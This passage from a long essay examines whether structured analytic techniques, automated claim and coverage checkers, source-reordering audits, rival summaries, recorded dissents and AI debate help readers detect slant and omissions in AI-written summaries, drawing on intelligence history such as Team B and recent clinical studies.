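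These gains are less impressive beside a simple baseline. Giving every tribe 25 per cent, with no knowledge of the problem, would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, lower than the individual analysts' error after correction. Averaging sets of random numbers also cut the error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers, because the random averages settle near 25 per cent for each tribe. But averaging more analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes from most to least likely, which averaging more random numbers did not. The analysts therefore had some knowledge that averaging brought out.

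In the experiment on overlapping evidence, group averages were less accurate after people used ACH than before, and the difference grew with the size of the group.

Averaging several readers' estimates from an AI summary helps only if the readers make different mistakes. Suppose three policymakers read the summary with four alarming reports and one reassuring one, and estimate the probability of an attack at 82, 89 and 96 per cent. Their average is 89 per cent, but the full set of reports supports 50 per cent. Averaging evens out the differences between their estimates but doesn't correct the slant they all took from the summary.

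### More favourable evidence

Other studies have been more favorable to structure, partly because they measured something other than accuracy. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, compared people who reasoned without help, people who followed a technique with fixed steps, and people who used TRACE, a web application that offers similar support but lets them choose how to proceed. The people who used TRACE reasoned best. An earlier paper on the same project, Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018), also found light structure more effective than rigid structure.

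The participants were members of the American public with university degrees, recruited online. The researchers graded the quality of the participants' written reasoning, which is different from whether they got the right answer. The fixed sequence also differed from ACH because it had no matrix and let people count supporting evidence. The result is therefore evidence for flexible support, but only indirect evidence against ACH.

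For the RAND pilot, Artner and colleagues read 63 finished intelligence reports from 2013 and 2014 and found explicit signs of structured techniques in 18: 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council products, and 8 of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on selected issues. Reports with structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. Those without them often assumed that current trends would continue, though many were still incisive and useful.

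The RAND study could not separate the effect of the techniques from the effects of the analysts and their topics. Analysts who choose to write about alternative futures may already think more broadly, and a paper built around scenarios will discuss several outcomes almost by definition. The reviewers also knew which reports used a technique, and they did not check whether any forecasts came true. Artner and colleagues present the study as an example of how agencies could evaluate the techniques, not as a final judgment on whether the techniques work.

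Older experiments on structured analytic techniques had mixed results. In a military study from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other. In experiments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in 2005, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that analysts use them to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one.

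The most favourable review is Coulthart's doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. From a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, Coulthart concluded that moderate to strong evidence supported ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. Weighting the evidence appeared to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and face-to-face collaboration made groups less creative. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported both findings.

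The favourable verdict on ACH was based on studies done before the larger randomised trials, when most experiments on it were very small and some had no proper control group. Coulthart's finding about weighting has held up better. It also counts against ACH's rule of looking for inconsistencies, because it suggests that assessing each item of evidence carefully helps more.

In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, a third said they never used structured analytic techniques. Analysts told RAND interviewers that they lacked the time, but Coulthart found no clear link between time pressure and use. Training and a belief in the techniques' value were better predictors of use.

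### Why the findings differ

The studies measured different outcomes. A technique can lead analysts to consider more possibilities without helping them pick the right one, as it might in the RAND reports. It can also improve how an argument reads. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that the US rules for analysts are based on the assumption that better reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. The British trial gives a reason to question that assumption. ACH users were much better at rating which facts were useful, but the best raters were no more accurate in their judgments than the rest. Heuer thought accuracy was a poor test of ACH because a well-reasoned estimate can turn out wrong when circumstances change.

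Training also differed, as did the versions of ACH that people learned. A half-day course may be too little for an eight-step method. But Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also note that a British defence manual departs from Heuer's method. Analysts following the manual score how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores, which is closer to Bayesian reasoning than to looking for inconsistencies. Two agencies that report using ACH may therefore be doing quite different things.

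The task used in the trials is probably the most important limit on applying their results to AI summaries. In the tribe problem, the researchers supplied every hypothesis and all the evidence, so brainstorming and searching for missing evidence could not help. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on a simple problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. This argument is persuasive for ACH's scoring, which only gets harder when evidence is vague, but less persuasive for steps meant to find what the researchers had already supplied. The trials therefore give good reason to doubt ACH's arithmetic, but provide little evidence about whether its questions would help someone notice a gap in a summary.

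### When the author of the summary uses a technique

A summary's author, whether a person or a model, has all the sources and can apply a technique to the full set. A matrix of all ten reports would show a tie. If the summary then leaned towards an attack, a reader who received both the summary and the matrix could see that they conflicted. Heuer's separate list of discarded items would also help a reader, since it records some of what the author considered and left out.

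However, a matrix may not show how its author actually reached a conclusion. In the British trial, 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that did not match their own scores. When a model writes both the matrix and the summary, it could leave the same five reports out of both, and the two would still agree. Only someone with the source set can tell whether the matrix is complete.

All the trials described here tested people, not language models. A model can fill in a matrix with a hundred rows, so it avoids the limit on human memory that led Heuer to develop ACH. But a model that follows the procedure literally would still ignore background frequencies and discard supporting evidence, and could count a repeated report several times. A developer who wants a structured summary might do better to have the model record how likely each report's contents would be under each hypothesis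 and which original source the report came from. A reviewer could then check individual entries and run the model again to see whether it gives the same scores.

### Questions a reader can ask

A reader with only the summary gains little from scoring its contents, as the matrix of five reports showed. The parts of the procedure that direct attention to what the summary omits are more promising. In step 2, Heuer has analysts ask what they should expect to see if a hypothesis were true, and he cites the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue was that a dog did not bark.

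The policymaker could write such a list before opening the summary. A government about to attack would probably call up reserves, close border crossings, send embassy families home and change the air force's routine. The summary covers none of these, although four of the omitted reports do. The policymaker can't tell whether the reserves are at home, nobody has checked, or the model left the answer out. But the list gives the policymaker four specific questions to ask someone who has the reports, and in this case the answers would sharply lower the probability of an attack.

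The hospital committee could do the same with the trials of the blood-thinning drug. Before reading the summary, members might list strokes, deaths, serious bleeding and dropouts. If the summary never mentions bleeding, the gap is then obvious. The method works best for subjects where people know what a full account should contain. It won't reveal an unexpected result, such as liver damage in a single trial, if nobody on the committee thought to list it.

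Statements that there is no evidence of something deserve particular attention, as Heuer's example of India's 1998 nuclear tests shows. US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term, but there would also have been no indication if the government was hiding its preparations. Heuer advised analysts who are about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see any. The phrase is even more ambiguous in an AI summary. "There is no evidence of serious bleeding" could mean that forty trials checked for bleeding and found none, that none of them checked, or that the model missed the three that did.

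A key assumptions check identifies the assumptions behind a judgment and tests each one. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA assessment in which analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each one, they set out the evidence for and against it, noted gaps in the information, considered what would follow if it were wrong, and asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. A reader can apply the same check to the assumptions involved in relying on an AI-written summary: that it covers all the reports, that the reports are independent of each other, and that the model could open every file. Most readers accept these without noticing, and none of them can be confirmed from the summary alone.

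Some indirect evidence supports questions of this kind. The one-line hint in Enke's experiment made people neglect the hidden numbers less, with no matrix and almost no effort. But those participants could work out what was missing. A reader of an AI summary who remembers that something may be missing still has to find out what it is, and for that Heuer advised returning to the original source material instead of relying on someone else's interpretation.

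## Whether checking a summary against its sources exposes slant

Summaries would have little point if every reader followed Heuer's advice and went back to the original material. Developers have therefore built tools that do part of the checking. Some link each claim to its source or test whether the sources support it, and others look for important material that the summary lacks. An auditor can also rerun the model with the documents in a different order.

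### Checking one claim at a time

A link lets the reader open the passage behind a sentence and compare the two. A claim-support test automates that comparison. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a checker that compares each statement with a reference text to see whether the text supports it.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed version of this check for AI answers about cancer treatment. A language model splits each answer into about seven "atomic facts", the smallest claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, a search program finds the seven most relevant passages in a database of medical guidelines, and the model labels the claim true or false. The model rewrites the false claims and rechecks them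 for up to three rounds, then rewrites the whole answer. On 40 real cases from a hospital's cancer board, half of the answers improved and 7.5 per cent got worse, although the check caught only a quarter of the hallucinations.

Automated checkers can do much better when the mistake is in the text. According to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8 per cent of the errors that researchers had inserted into simulated discharge summaries, while cancer specialists found 47.8 per cent on average.

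Even a perfect checker would pass the slanted summary of the possible attack, because a report supports each of its five statements. The check starts from those statements, so it doesn't detect that the summary left out the other five reports. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) notes that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect".

Checking each claim in a summary against its source catches some slant within claims. A strict checker comparing the Iraq estimate's key judgments with its main text could have marked the flat statement about weapons as stronger than its source. If the drafters had left weapons out of the key judgments, the checker would have had nothing to mark.

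Correcting claims may also do little for completeness. In the cancer study, a judging model scored the completeness of GPT-4o's answers at 93 out of 100 before the check and 92 afterwards. Scores for MedGemma, a weaker model, rose from 81 to 86. Rewriting therefore sometimes adds missing material, but the procedure doesn't search for it.

### What hospital summaries leave out

Hospitals provide the best evidence on how often AI summaries omit information in practice. When a patient goes home, a doctor writes a discharge summary of the stay for whoever treats the patient next. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted these summaries for 11 doctors. The system checked its drafts against the notes and added citations to reduce hallucinations. Doctors commented on 100 of the drafts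 and reported hallucinations in 2 per cent of them, inaccuracies in 20 per cent and omissions in 25 per cent.

The doctors rated 88 per cent of the drafts as having no potential for harm, and the researchers wrote that the omissions had not altered immediate treatment decisions. However, these doctors were treating the patients and could notice a gap from memory, unlike a family doctor who receives the summary a week later.

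Other studies show a similar pattern. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors commenting on 147 summaries complained 46 times of missing information and 5 times of invented or wrong information. One doctor noted that a summary left out a patient's kidney transplant assessment, which was in a note the model had received. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could process only a few notes at a time, so some information was missing because the model never received the notes containing it. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, 47 per cent of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits omitted something clinically relevant, though individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

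These figures count only the omissions that reviewers noticed. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians compared summaries with their sources and highlighted important content that was missing. Without help, they found 50.4 per cent of the omissions GPT-5 had identified beforehand. The true omission rate in ordinary use is therefore probably higher than doctors' comments suggest.

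### Looking for what is missing

A coverage test starts from the sources instead of the summary. It must identify the important facts in the sources, then check which ones the summary omits. The second step is much like a claim-support test in reverse. The first step requires a standard of importance, and researchers have tried different ways of setting one.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses doctors' past behaviour to look for omissions in AI summaries of hospital stays. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would reflect in the summary. For a new patient, the program picks the 100 sentences with the highest predicted importance. A language model then removes those the AI summary already covers, leaving the rest as candidate omissions.

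Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten candidate omissions that the learned standard ranked highest for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71. When a language model judged importance instead, the figures were 83 and 17. The learned standard found an omission that both clinicians confirmed in 24 of the 25 summaries, a far higher share than the quarter of drafts that drew complaints in the Stanford pilot. But the pilot's drafts went through more checks, and people may be more likely to agree that something is an omission when they see it on a list of suspected ones. Lin and colleagues did not include false candidates to measure that tendency. They also don't know how many omissions their program missed, since finding out would mean reading about 580 sentences per patient.

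In Bedi and colleagues' system, a language model scores every source sentence for how important it is and how well the summary covers it. The researchers use labelled examples to set the cut-offs so that, on average, the system misses no more than a chosen share of omissions, 15 per cent in the main tests. When clinicians had the system's flags, the share of omissions that either they or the system picked out rose from 50.4 to 79.0 per cent, with no increase in review time. The share that clinicians picked out themselves rose only to 60.3 per cent, and that rise could be due to chance. By an automated count, the clinicians' edits improved the summaries about equally with and without the flags.

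Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary covers a fact without searching the summary for it. They change the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall sharply if the summary reports the fact and hardly change if it omits it. Given one summary of each kind, the method ranked them correctly about 76 to 83 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the best method that only compared the fact with the summary. After the researchers adjusted for the effect of rewording, the figure fell to between 59 and 62 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone also has to name the fact to test, so the method has the same weakness as a reader's list of expected topics.

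### Which way the omissions lean

These tools list omissions but do not sort them by the conclusion they would support, so a slanted summary and a balanced one could both show five missing reports. In the example of the possible attack, the summary is slanted because four of the missing reports are reassuring and only one is alarming. An auditor who runs a coverage test therefore also has to mark each omission as favouring one side, the other or neither.

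The Stanford doctors' comments show why this step matters. They found that diagnostic uncertainty and competing diagnoses, among other things, were missing. These omissions favour the summary's diagnosis and make it look more certain, much as the loss of caveats did in the public paper on Iraq. A tally would hide this slant if it counted a missing alternative diagnosis the same as a missing plan for a stable chronic condition.

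Sorting is harder when a fact bears on several questions. "The army has cancelled leave" suggests an attack is coming, but it fits a coup equally well, so the auditor has to know which decision the summary will inform.

### Changing the order of the sources

Rerunning the model with the reports shuffled tests whether a report's position affects its inclusion in the summary. Suppose the model summarises the ten reports 40 times, in a new random order each time, and a program records which reports appear. The report that the government has not called up reserves might appear in 16 of the 20 summaries when it was among the first five reports, and in 6 of the 20 when it was among the last five. Its importance did not change between runs, so its position probably explains the difference. A few runs in a fixed order would show how much the summaries vary without shuffling.

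An advantage of this test over a coverage test is that nobody has to decide how important the report is, because its importance shouldn't depend on where the file was in the queue. Shuffling dated records can remove information about what happened first unless every document carries its date.

A preference that the model got from training or from a developer's instructions can persist whatever order the reports are in. If the model leaves out the report about reserves in 38 of 40 runs, regardless of the report's position, the reordering test does not detect this preference. The auditor can still use those runs to count how often each side's reports appear.

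### An audit of the ten reports

How lopsided a summary must be before an auditor should suspect the model depends on how likely that result is by chance. If five of ten reports are alarming and the model chooses five of the ten at random, there are 252 possible selections, with results as follows.

| Alarming reports in the summary | Ways to choose them | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4% |
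| 1 | 25 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 39.7% |
| 3 | 100 | 39.7% |
| 4 | 25 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.4% |

Four or more alarming reports turn up in 26 of the 252 choices, or about 10 per cent, so one such summary is weak evidence of slant. If the choices are independent, the probability of three such summaries in a row by chance is (26/252)³, or about 1 in 900. If the auditor would have been equally suspicious of three reassuring summaries, the probability of either result is about 1 in 450.

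An agency that checks 900 groups of three summaries should still expect about one group to look alarming even if the model has no slant. Separately written summaries also may not be independent evidence. If a model makes the same choice every time it gets the same ten reports, running it three times adds nothing to the first result. The auditor needs different source sets, each with a known balance.

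Milder slants take more summaries to detect. A summary that selects reports at random includes 2.5 alarming ones on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a model that averages 3, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about 17 summaries. To detect a model that averages 2.7, the auditor needs about 110.

The calculation also assumes that random choice is the right comparison, which is true only because the ten reports are equally strong. Real reports vary in strength. If the four alarming ones came from satellite photographs and the reassuring ones from rumours, a good analyst would choose the alarming ones every time, and an auditor using this calculation would wrongly conclude that the analyst's summary was slanted. Auditors therefore have to agree on a baseline before they count.

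Such agreement is hard to get even among doctors. In Lin and colleagues' study, both clinicians confirmed only half of the omissions that at least one of them had confirmed. In Bedi and colleagues' tests on short records of doctor–patient conversations, the system missed 6.7 per cent of the omissions by one clinician's standard and 21.0 per cent by another's.

US intelligence agencies at least have written standards to start from. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of an Air Force wing ask how to verify that language models meet Directive 203's requirements of objectivity, political independence and traceability to sources. The project description gives no method or results. Links to sources and tests of whether those sources support each claim would help mainly with traceability. To test objectivity, someone would have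 to decide which omitted reports an analyst should have acknowledged.

### Whether more trust is a gain

In 2026, Adams, a co-author of the cancer study, led a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians assessed AI recommendations for cancer treatment. Vladika and colleagues report that splitting the recommendations into individual claims with links to the guidelines raised clinicians' trust substantially more than traditional ways of explaining an AI's output.

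Confirming a summary's claims against its sources gives readers reason to trust it more, which clearly helps if the claims are sound and the summary is complete. If the summary left out important evidence, the extra trust can make the decision worse. Suppose a wary policymaker gives each report in the attack summary half its proper weight because the model might have invented it. The four alarming reports and one reassuring one then produce odds of about 2.8:1, or 74 per cent, just under the 75 per cent at which the policymaker would mobilise. If a checker then correctly confirms all five claims, the policymaker gives them full weight, arrives at 89 per cent and mobilises, although the full set of ten reports supports only 50 per cent.

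Trust can also rise without any checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers. Citations increased trust even when the researchers took them at random from other people's questions, though relevant citations increased it more. Participants checked the citations for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had them.

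*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But in cases where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors who thought that none of the citations supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

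These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive citations at random. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, which would make doctors more likely both to accept them and to see support in the source. Still, a selective summary also gives readers real passages that seem to support its conclusion, and it doesn't link to the omitted passage that would have changed their minds.

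A display could show how many source reports the summary leaves out as well as how many of its claims are supported, for example "5 of 5 claims supported; 5 of 10 reports not mentioned". That would show readers what the check had established without implying that the whole summary was sound. None of these experiments tested such a display.

### Access, time and shared bias

Every check in this section requires the sources, which the people with most reason to check often can't get. Citizens who read the public paper on Iraq couldn't read the classified estimate, and patients' records are confidential too. An organisation can run the checks itself, but it may not want to send its documents to an outside company's model. Bedi and colleagues tried a small model that can run on a hospital's own computers. To meet the same safety target on records of doctor–patient conversations, it had to flag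 84 per cent of the source sentences as possible omissions, compared with 29 per cent for GPT-5-mini. It also flagged every sentence in the summaries as possibly unsupported.

Computing costs are modest by comparison. Lin and colleagues' program takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. Vladika and colleagues' procedure processes about ten times as much text as writing the answer required. That would be a significant expense for a busy service, but not for a single decision about a drug.

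Reviewers' time is the larger burden. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study spent about 11 minutes on each review, with or without flags. For long records that the summary had compressed heavily, the system had to flag 62 to 72 per cent of source sentences to meet its target. If the same were true of the committee's forty trial reports, members would have to read 50,000 to 58,000 of the 80,000 words, and the summary would save them very little reading. Allowing the system to miss more omissions would reduce the number of flagged sentences, but someone would then have to decide how many missed omissions the committee can tolerate.

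An automated checker may also share the summariser's bias. If both models learned from similar texts that bleeding is a minor detail, the summariser will leave it out and the checker will not flag the omission. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the omissions and GPT-5-mini to detect them, and they acknowledge that the two may make the same mistakes. They simulated this problem for hallucinations by corrupting the labels to match the detector's errors. On one set of hospital records, the share of summaries with an undetected hallucination rose to 27 per cent, above the 15 per cent target.

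Using a checker from another developer should help, provided the two models didn't learn the same habits. Lin and colleagues base their standard of importance on doctors' judgments, which reduces some of the dependence on a model's judgment but brings in the doctors' habits. In the chart-review study, one summary left out a patient's severe premenstrual disorder although doctors had changed her medication for it, and a reviewer wondered whether the model was biased against considering women's symptoms. If doctors had also tended to leave such symptoms out of their summaries, a program trained on those summaries would learn to treat the omission as normal.

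## Whether rival summaries and recorded dissent help

An automated checker may share the summariser's blind spots, and nothing in its task directs it to the evidence that would change the reader's mind. Asking for a rival summary gives a model a reason to look for that evidence. If one model has to argue for the blood-thinning drug and another against it, the second has to look for evidence of bleeding, because bleeding is the best argument against the drug.

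### When competition brings out the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competing parties who can hide evidence, but not falsify it, will together reveal everything relevant. A sophisticated reader who knows what evidence should exist and what each party wants may not need the competition, because they can infer that missing evidence is unfavorable to the party withholding it. For a reader without that knowledge, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In later work on competing persuaders, Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

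Suppose a policymaker believes every report he sees and never wonders what he hasn't been shown. One adviser wants him to mobilise troops, another wants him not to, and both have all ten reports on a possible attack. If he has seen only the alarming summary and puts the probability of an attack at 89 per cent, the second adviser can lower his estimate to 50 per cent by showing him the other five reports. If he has seen mostly reassuring reports, the first adviser can raise his estimate to 50 per cent in the same way. Whenever his belief differs from what the full set supports, one adviser gains by showing him all ten reports, so he ends up well informed without being suspicious.

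The argument holds only if both advisers have all the evidence, the policymaker has time for whatever they show him, and the advisers disagree about what matters. For example, two advisers who argue over an attack have no reason to mention a coup, and two companies selling similar blood thinners gain nothing by revealing that all such drugs cause bleeding.

### Two slanted summaries of the ten reports

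A summary has limited space, so neither side can disclose everything. Suppose the first summary covers four alarming reports and one reassuring one, and the second covers four reassuring reports and one alarming one. If the summaries share no reports, the policymaker has all ten and his odds are 1:1. If they overlap and he counts each report only once, his odds are between 1:2 and 2:1, a probability of 33 to 67 per cent. Either way, the probability stays below the 75 per cent at which he would mobilise.

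The rival summary may also bring out facts about the sources. If the four alarming reports all came from one informant, that is the strongest argument for the reassuring side. A second neutral summary by the same model might well omit it again.

Opposed summaries work less well when the evidence is lopsided. If eight of the ten reports were alarming and two reassuring, the full set would give odds of 2⁸ × (½)², or 64:1, which is about 98 per cent. Suppose one side summarises five of the alarming reports and the other summarises the only two reassuring ones. Together the summaries give odds of 8:1, or 89 per cent. A reader who notices only that both cases are competent and similar in length may end up nearer 50 per cent. A verified count of the reports each side had to choose from would correct some of this.

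### Multiple advocacy and devil's advocates

Governments have long had rival advisers, but these advisers are not necessarily evenly matched. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed turning disputes inside a government into a balanced debate in front of the president or another executive. He gave the executive three duties: to make sure every interesting option has an advocate, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, and watch for nine possible malfunctions in the process.

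The second duty matters because the advisers who see the president often, argue well or have allies in Congress may not be the ones with the best evidence. George also warned that a crisis strains such a debate just when the executive most needs it. AI models could ease the time pressure by writing both cases in minutes, but they may not write both equally well. GPT-4o's conservative history of the Seattle strike and the student protests seems to have been less persuasive than its liberal one.

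Assigning someone to play devil's advocate takes fewer resources. George cites James Thomson, a former official, who described how devil's advocates became "domesticated" in the Johnson administration's debates on Vietnam. Their colleagues heard the objections, felt that they had considered the other side, and carried on. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, concludes after three decades of research that the practice helps somewhat against conformity but is seriously difficult to implement. Coulthart's more favourable review, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, found that conflict tends to improve analysis.

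A model instructed to argue against the drug is a devil's advocate too. Committee members who know that it would have argued for the drug if asked may discount its case, even if the bleeding it reports is real.

### Team B

In 1976, the US government ran something close to a trial of rival summaries. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought that National Intelligence Estimates underrated Soviet nuclear forces. It had some grounds for this view, since the intelligence agencies had predicted in 1964 that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. Director of Central Intelligence George H. W. Bush agreed to let outside experts study the agencies' data and write competing assessments. Two panels studied technical questions, and a third, which people usually mean when they say "Team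 B", studied Soviet objectives.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) approved of the idea but criticised how the organisers carried it out. The technical panels had a useful exchange with the agencies' analysts. The committee thought the conclusions of the panel on objectives were predetermined because its members reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents, so nobody performed George's second duty. Someone then leaked one-sided details to the press.

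In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff compared the panel's claims with later evidence and found that nearly all its criticisms of the estimate were wrong.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Mobile defence against ballistic missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
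| SS-20 missiles | Might become intercontinental missiles, a "serious concern" | None did |
| Military spending | The civilian economy imposed no limit on strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of spending |

Team B even treated the absence of intelligence on a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as ominous.

Garthoff had disputed alarmist readings of Soviet policy in the 1970s, so he was not a neutral judge. But Podvig (2008) used Soviet archives in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* and reached a similar verdict on the missiles. Experts measure a missile's accuracy by the radius within which half its warheads should land. Before Team B, US agencies put this radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Afterwards, they generally assumed about 400. The Soviet records give 650 to 700, so the earlier estimate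 already overstated the missiles' accuracy and the later one overstated it more.

Podvig links the revision to Team B's challenge, whereas Garthoff attributes the overestimates of the late 1970s to Soviet flight tests that went better than expected. Either way, the case shows a weakness in the argument for competition. A rival account helps if the first one errs in the opposite direction, but if both err in the same direction, the more extreme one can make the other look cautious.

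Soviet intentions are harder to check. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the Soviets had accepted by the late 1960s that nuclear forces could deter an attack, and that nearly all the officials interviewed had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. Their accounts fit poorly with Team B's picture of a state preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, but former officials have reasons to describe their own country as defensive.

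Some analysts still credit Team B with asking good questions. According to the introduction to its report in *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025), the pitfalls Team B identified, such as studying each weapons programme in isolation, still affect American assessments. A criticism of method can be sound even if the accompanying forecasts were wrong. Garthoff complains that the government needed a more imaginative "Team C". The two sides were arguing about how far Soviet power would grow, but within ten years a weakening Soviet Union was urging radical disarmament.

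### Dissents in intelligence estimates

US intelligence estimates allow a more routine form of rivalry, because an agency that disagrees can record a dissent in the text or a footnote. In 1969, an aide to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to a draft estimate's judgment that the Soviet Union could not acquire the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. CIA Director Richard Helms deleted the paragraph containing that judgment. According to Garthoff, the State Department's intelligence bureau then restored the passage as its own dissent, which kept the judgment in the estimate.

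The truth can lie outside the range of estimates even when a dissent is recorded. The Air Force dissented from the 1964 missile forecast with an estimate of 600 to 900, which was also far too low.

It is also hard to know how much attention dissents receive. In December 1976, the State Department dissented, doubting that Soviet leaders saw a war-winning position as a practical objective. The military services dissented in the opposite direction, and alarm about the vulnerability of American missiles grew over the next few years. By March 1980, the main text of the estimate was much closer to the State Department's view, but CIA director Stansfield Turner had written much of that text himself, which may explain the change better than any rereading of the old dissent.

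Dissents probably have most influence on readers who are already looking for a counterargument. Sceptical senators used the dissents in the 2002 Iraq estimate, while readers of the public paper never saw the agencies' names or the footnote. An AI summary could similarly hide a dissent by condensing it and the majority view into one sentence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended in 1978 that estimates openly express differences of judgment and give the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each. A developer could ask for this in AI summaries, and a checker with the sources could test whether the summary kept each dissent.

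### Debates between AI models

The experiments closest to a test of rival summaries are debates in which two AI models argue for different answers and a person chooses between them. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A consultant resembles a single slanted summary, except that the reader can often ask it questions.

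In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 Americans judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Each participant recorded an answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters arguing opposite sides or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The models had reference sources to cite. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a consultant.

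The participants also stated how confident they were. Rahman and colleagues graded these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy, where they had a single adviser. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25, which is better than participants did with consultancy.

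In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people and unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each, and each participant judged one case. The researchers had about half the participants start with a false belief about the general subject. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

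The improvement is real but modest, since random guessing would score 50 per cent. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve, and the 9-point gap between the groups' final scores is small for groups of this size.

Combining judgments helped more. When the researchers grouped participants and took a majority vote after the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Group discussion after reading the debate did not improve accuracy. A hospital committee that reads opposing summaries might therefore benefit from voting privately before discussing the case.

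Earlier results reviewed by Carro and colleagues fit the theory fairly well. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Readers of AI summaries are usually in the position of the judge who cannot see the text, because the model has processed documents that they haven't read. However, in some of the first experiments, short debates did not help judges who lacked full access to the text.

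### Evidence for and against each option

A single system can also present both sides. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this approach, which he called *evaluative AI*, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it but need not recommend anything. Such a system could comply with a ban on recommendations and still give the reader some protection against a one-sided case.

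Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that scores each piece of evidence by its weight:

*weight* = log [P(evidence, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence, if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Using base-2 logarithms, each alarming report about the attack would score +1 and each reassuring one −1, so the ten scores would add up to zero.

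Participants judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, some saw only that evidence, and some saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The last group made better decisions than the others and followed wrong predictions less often than the group that saw the prediction, but it also rejected correct ones slightly more often.

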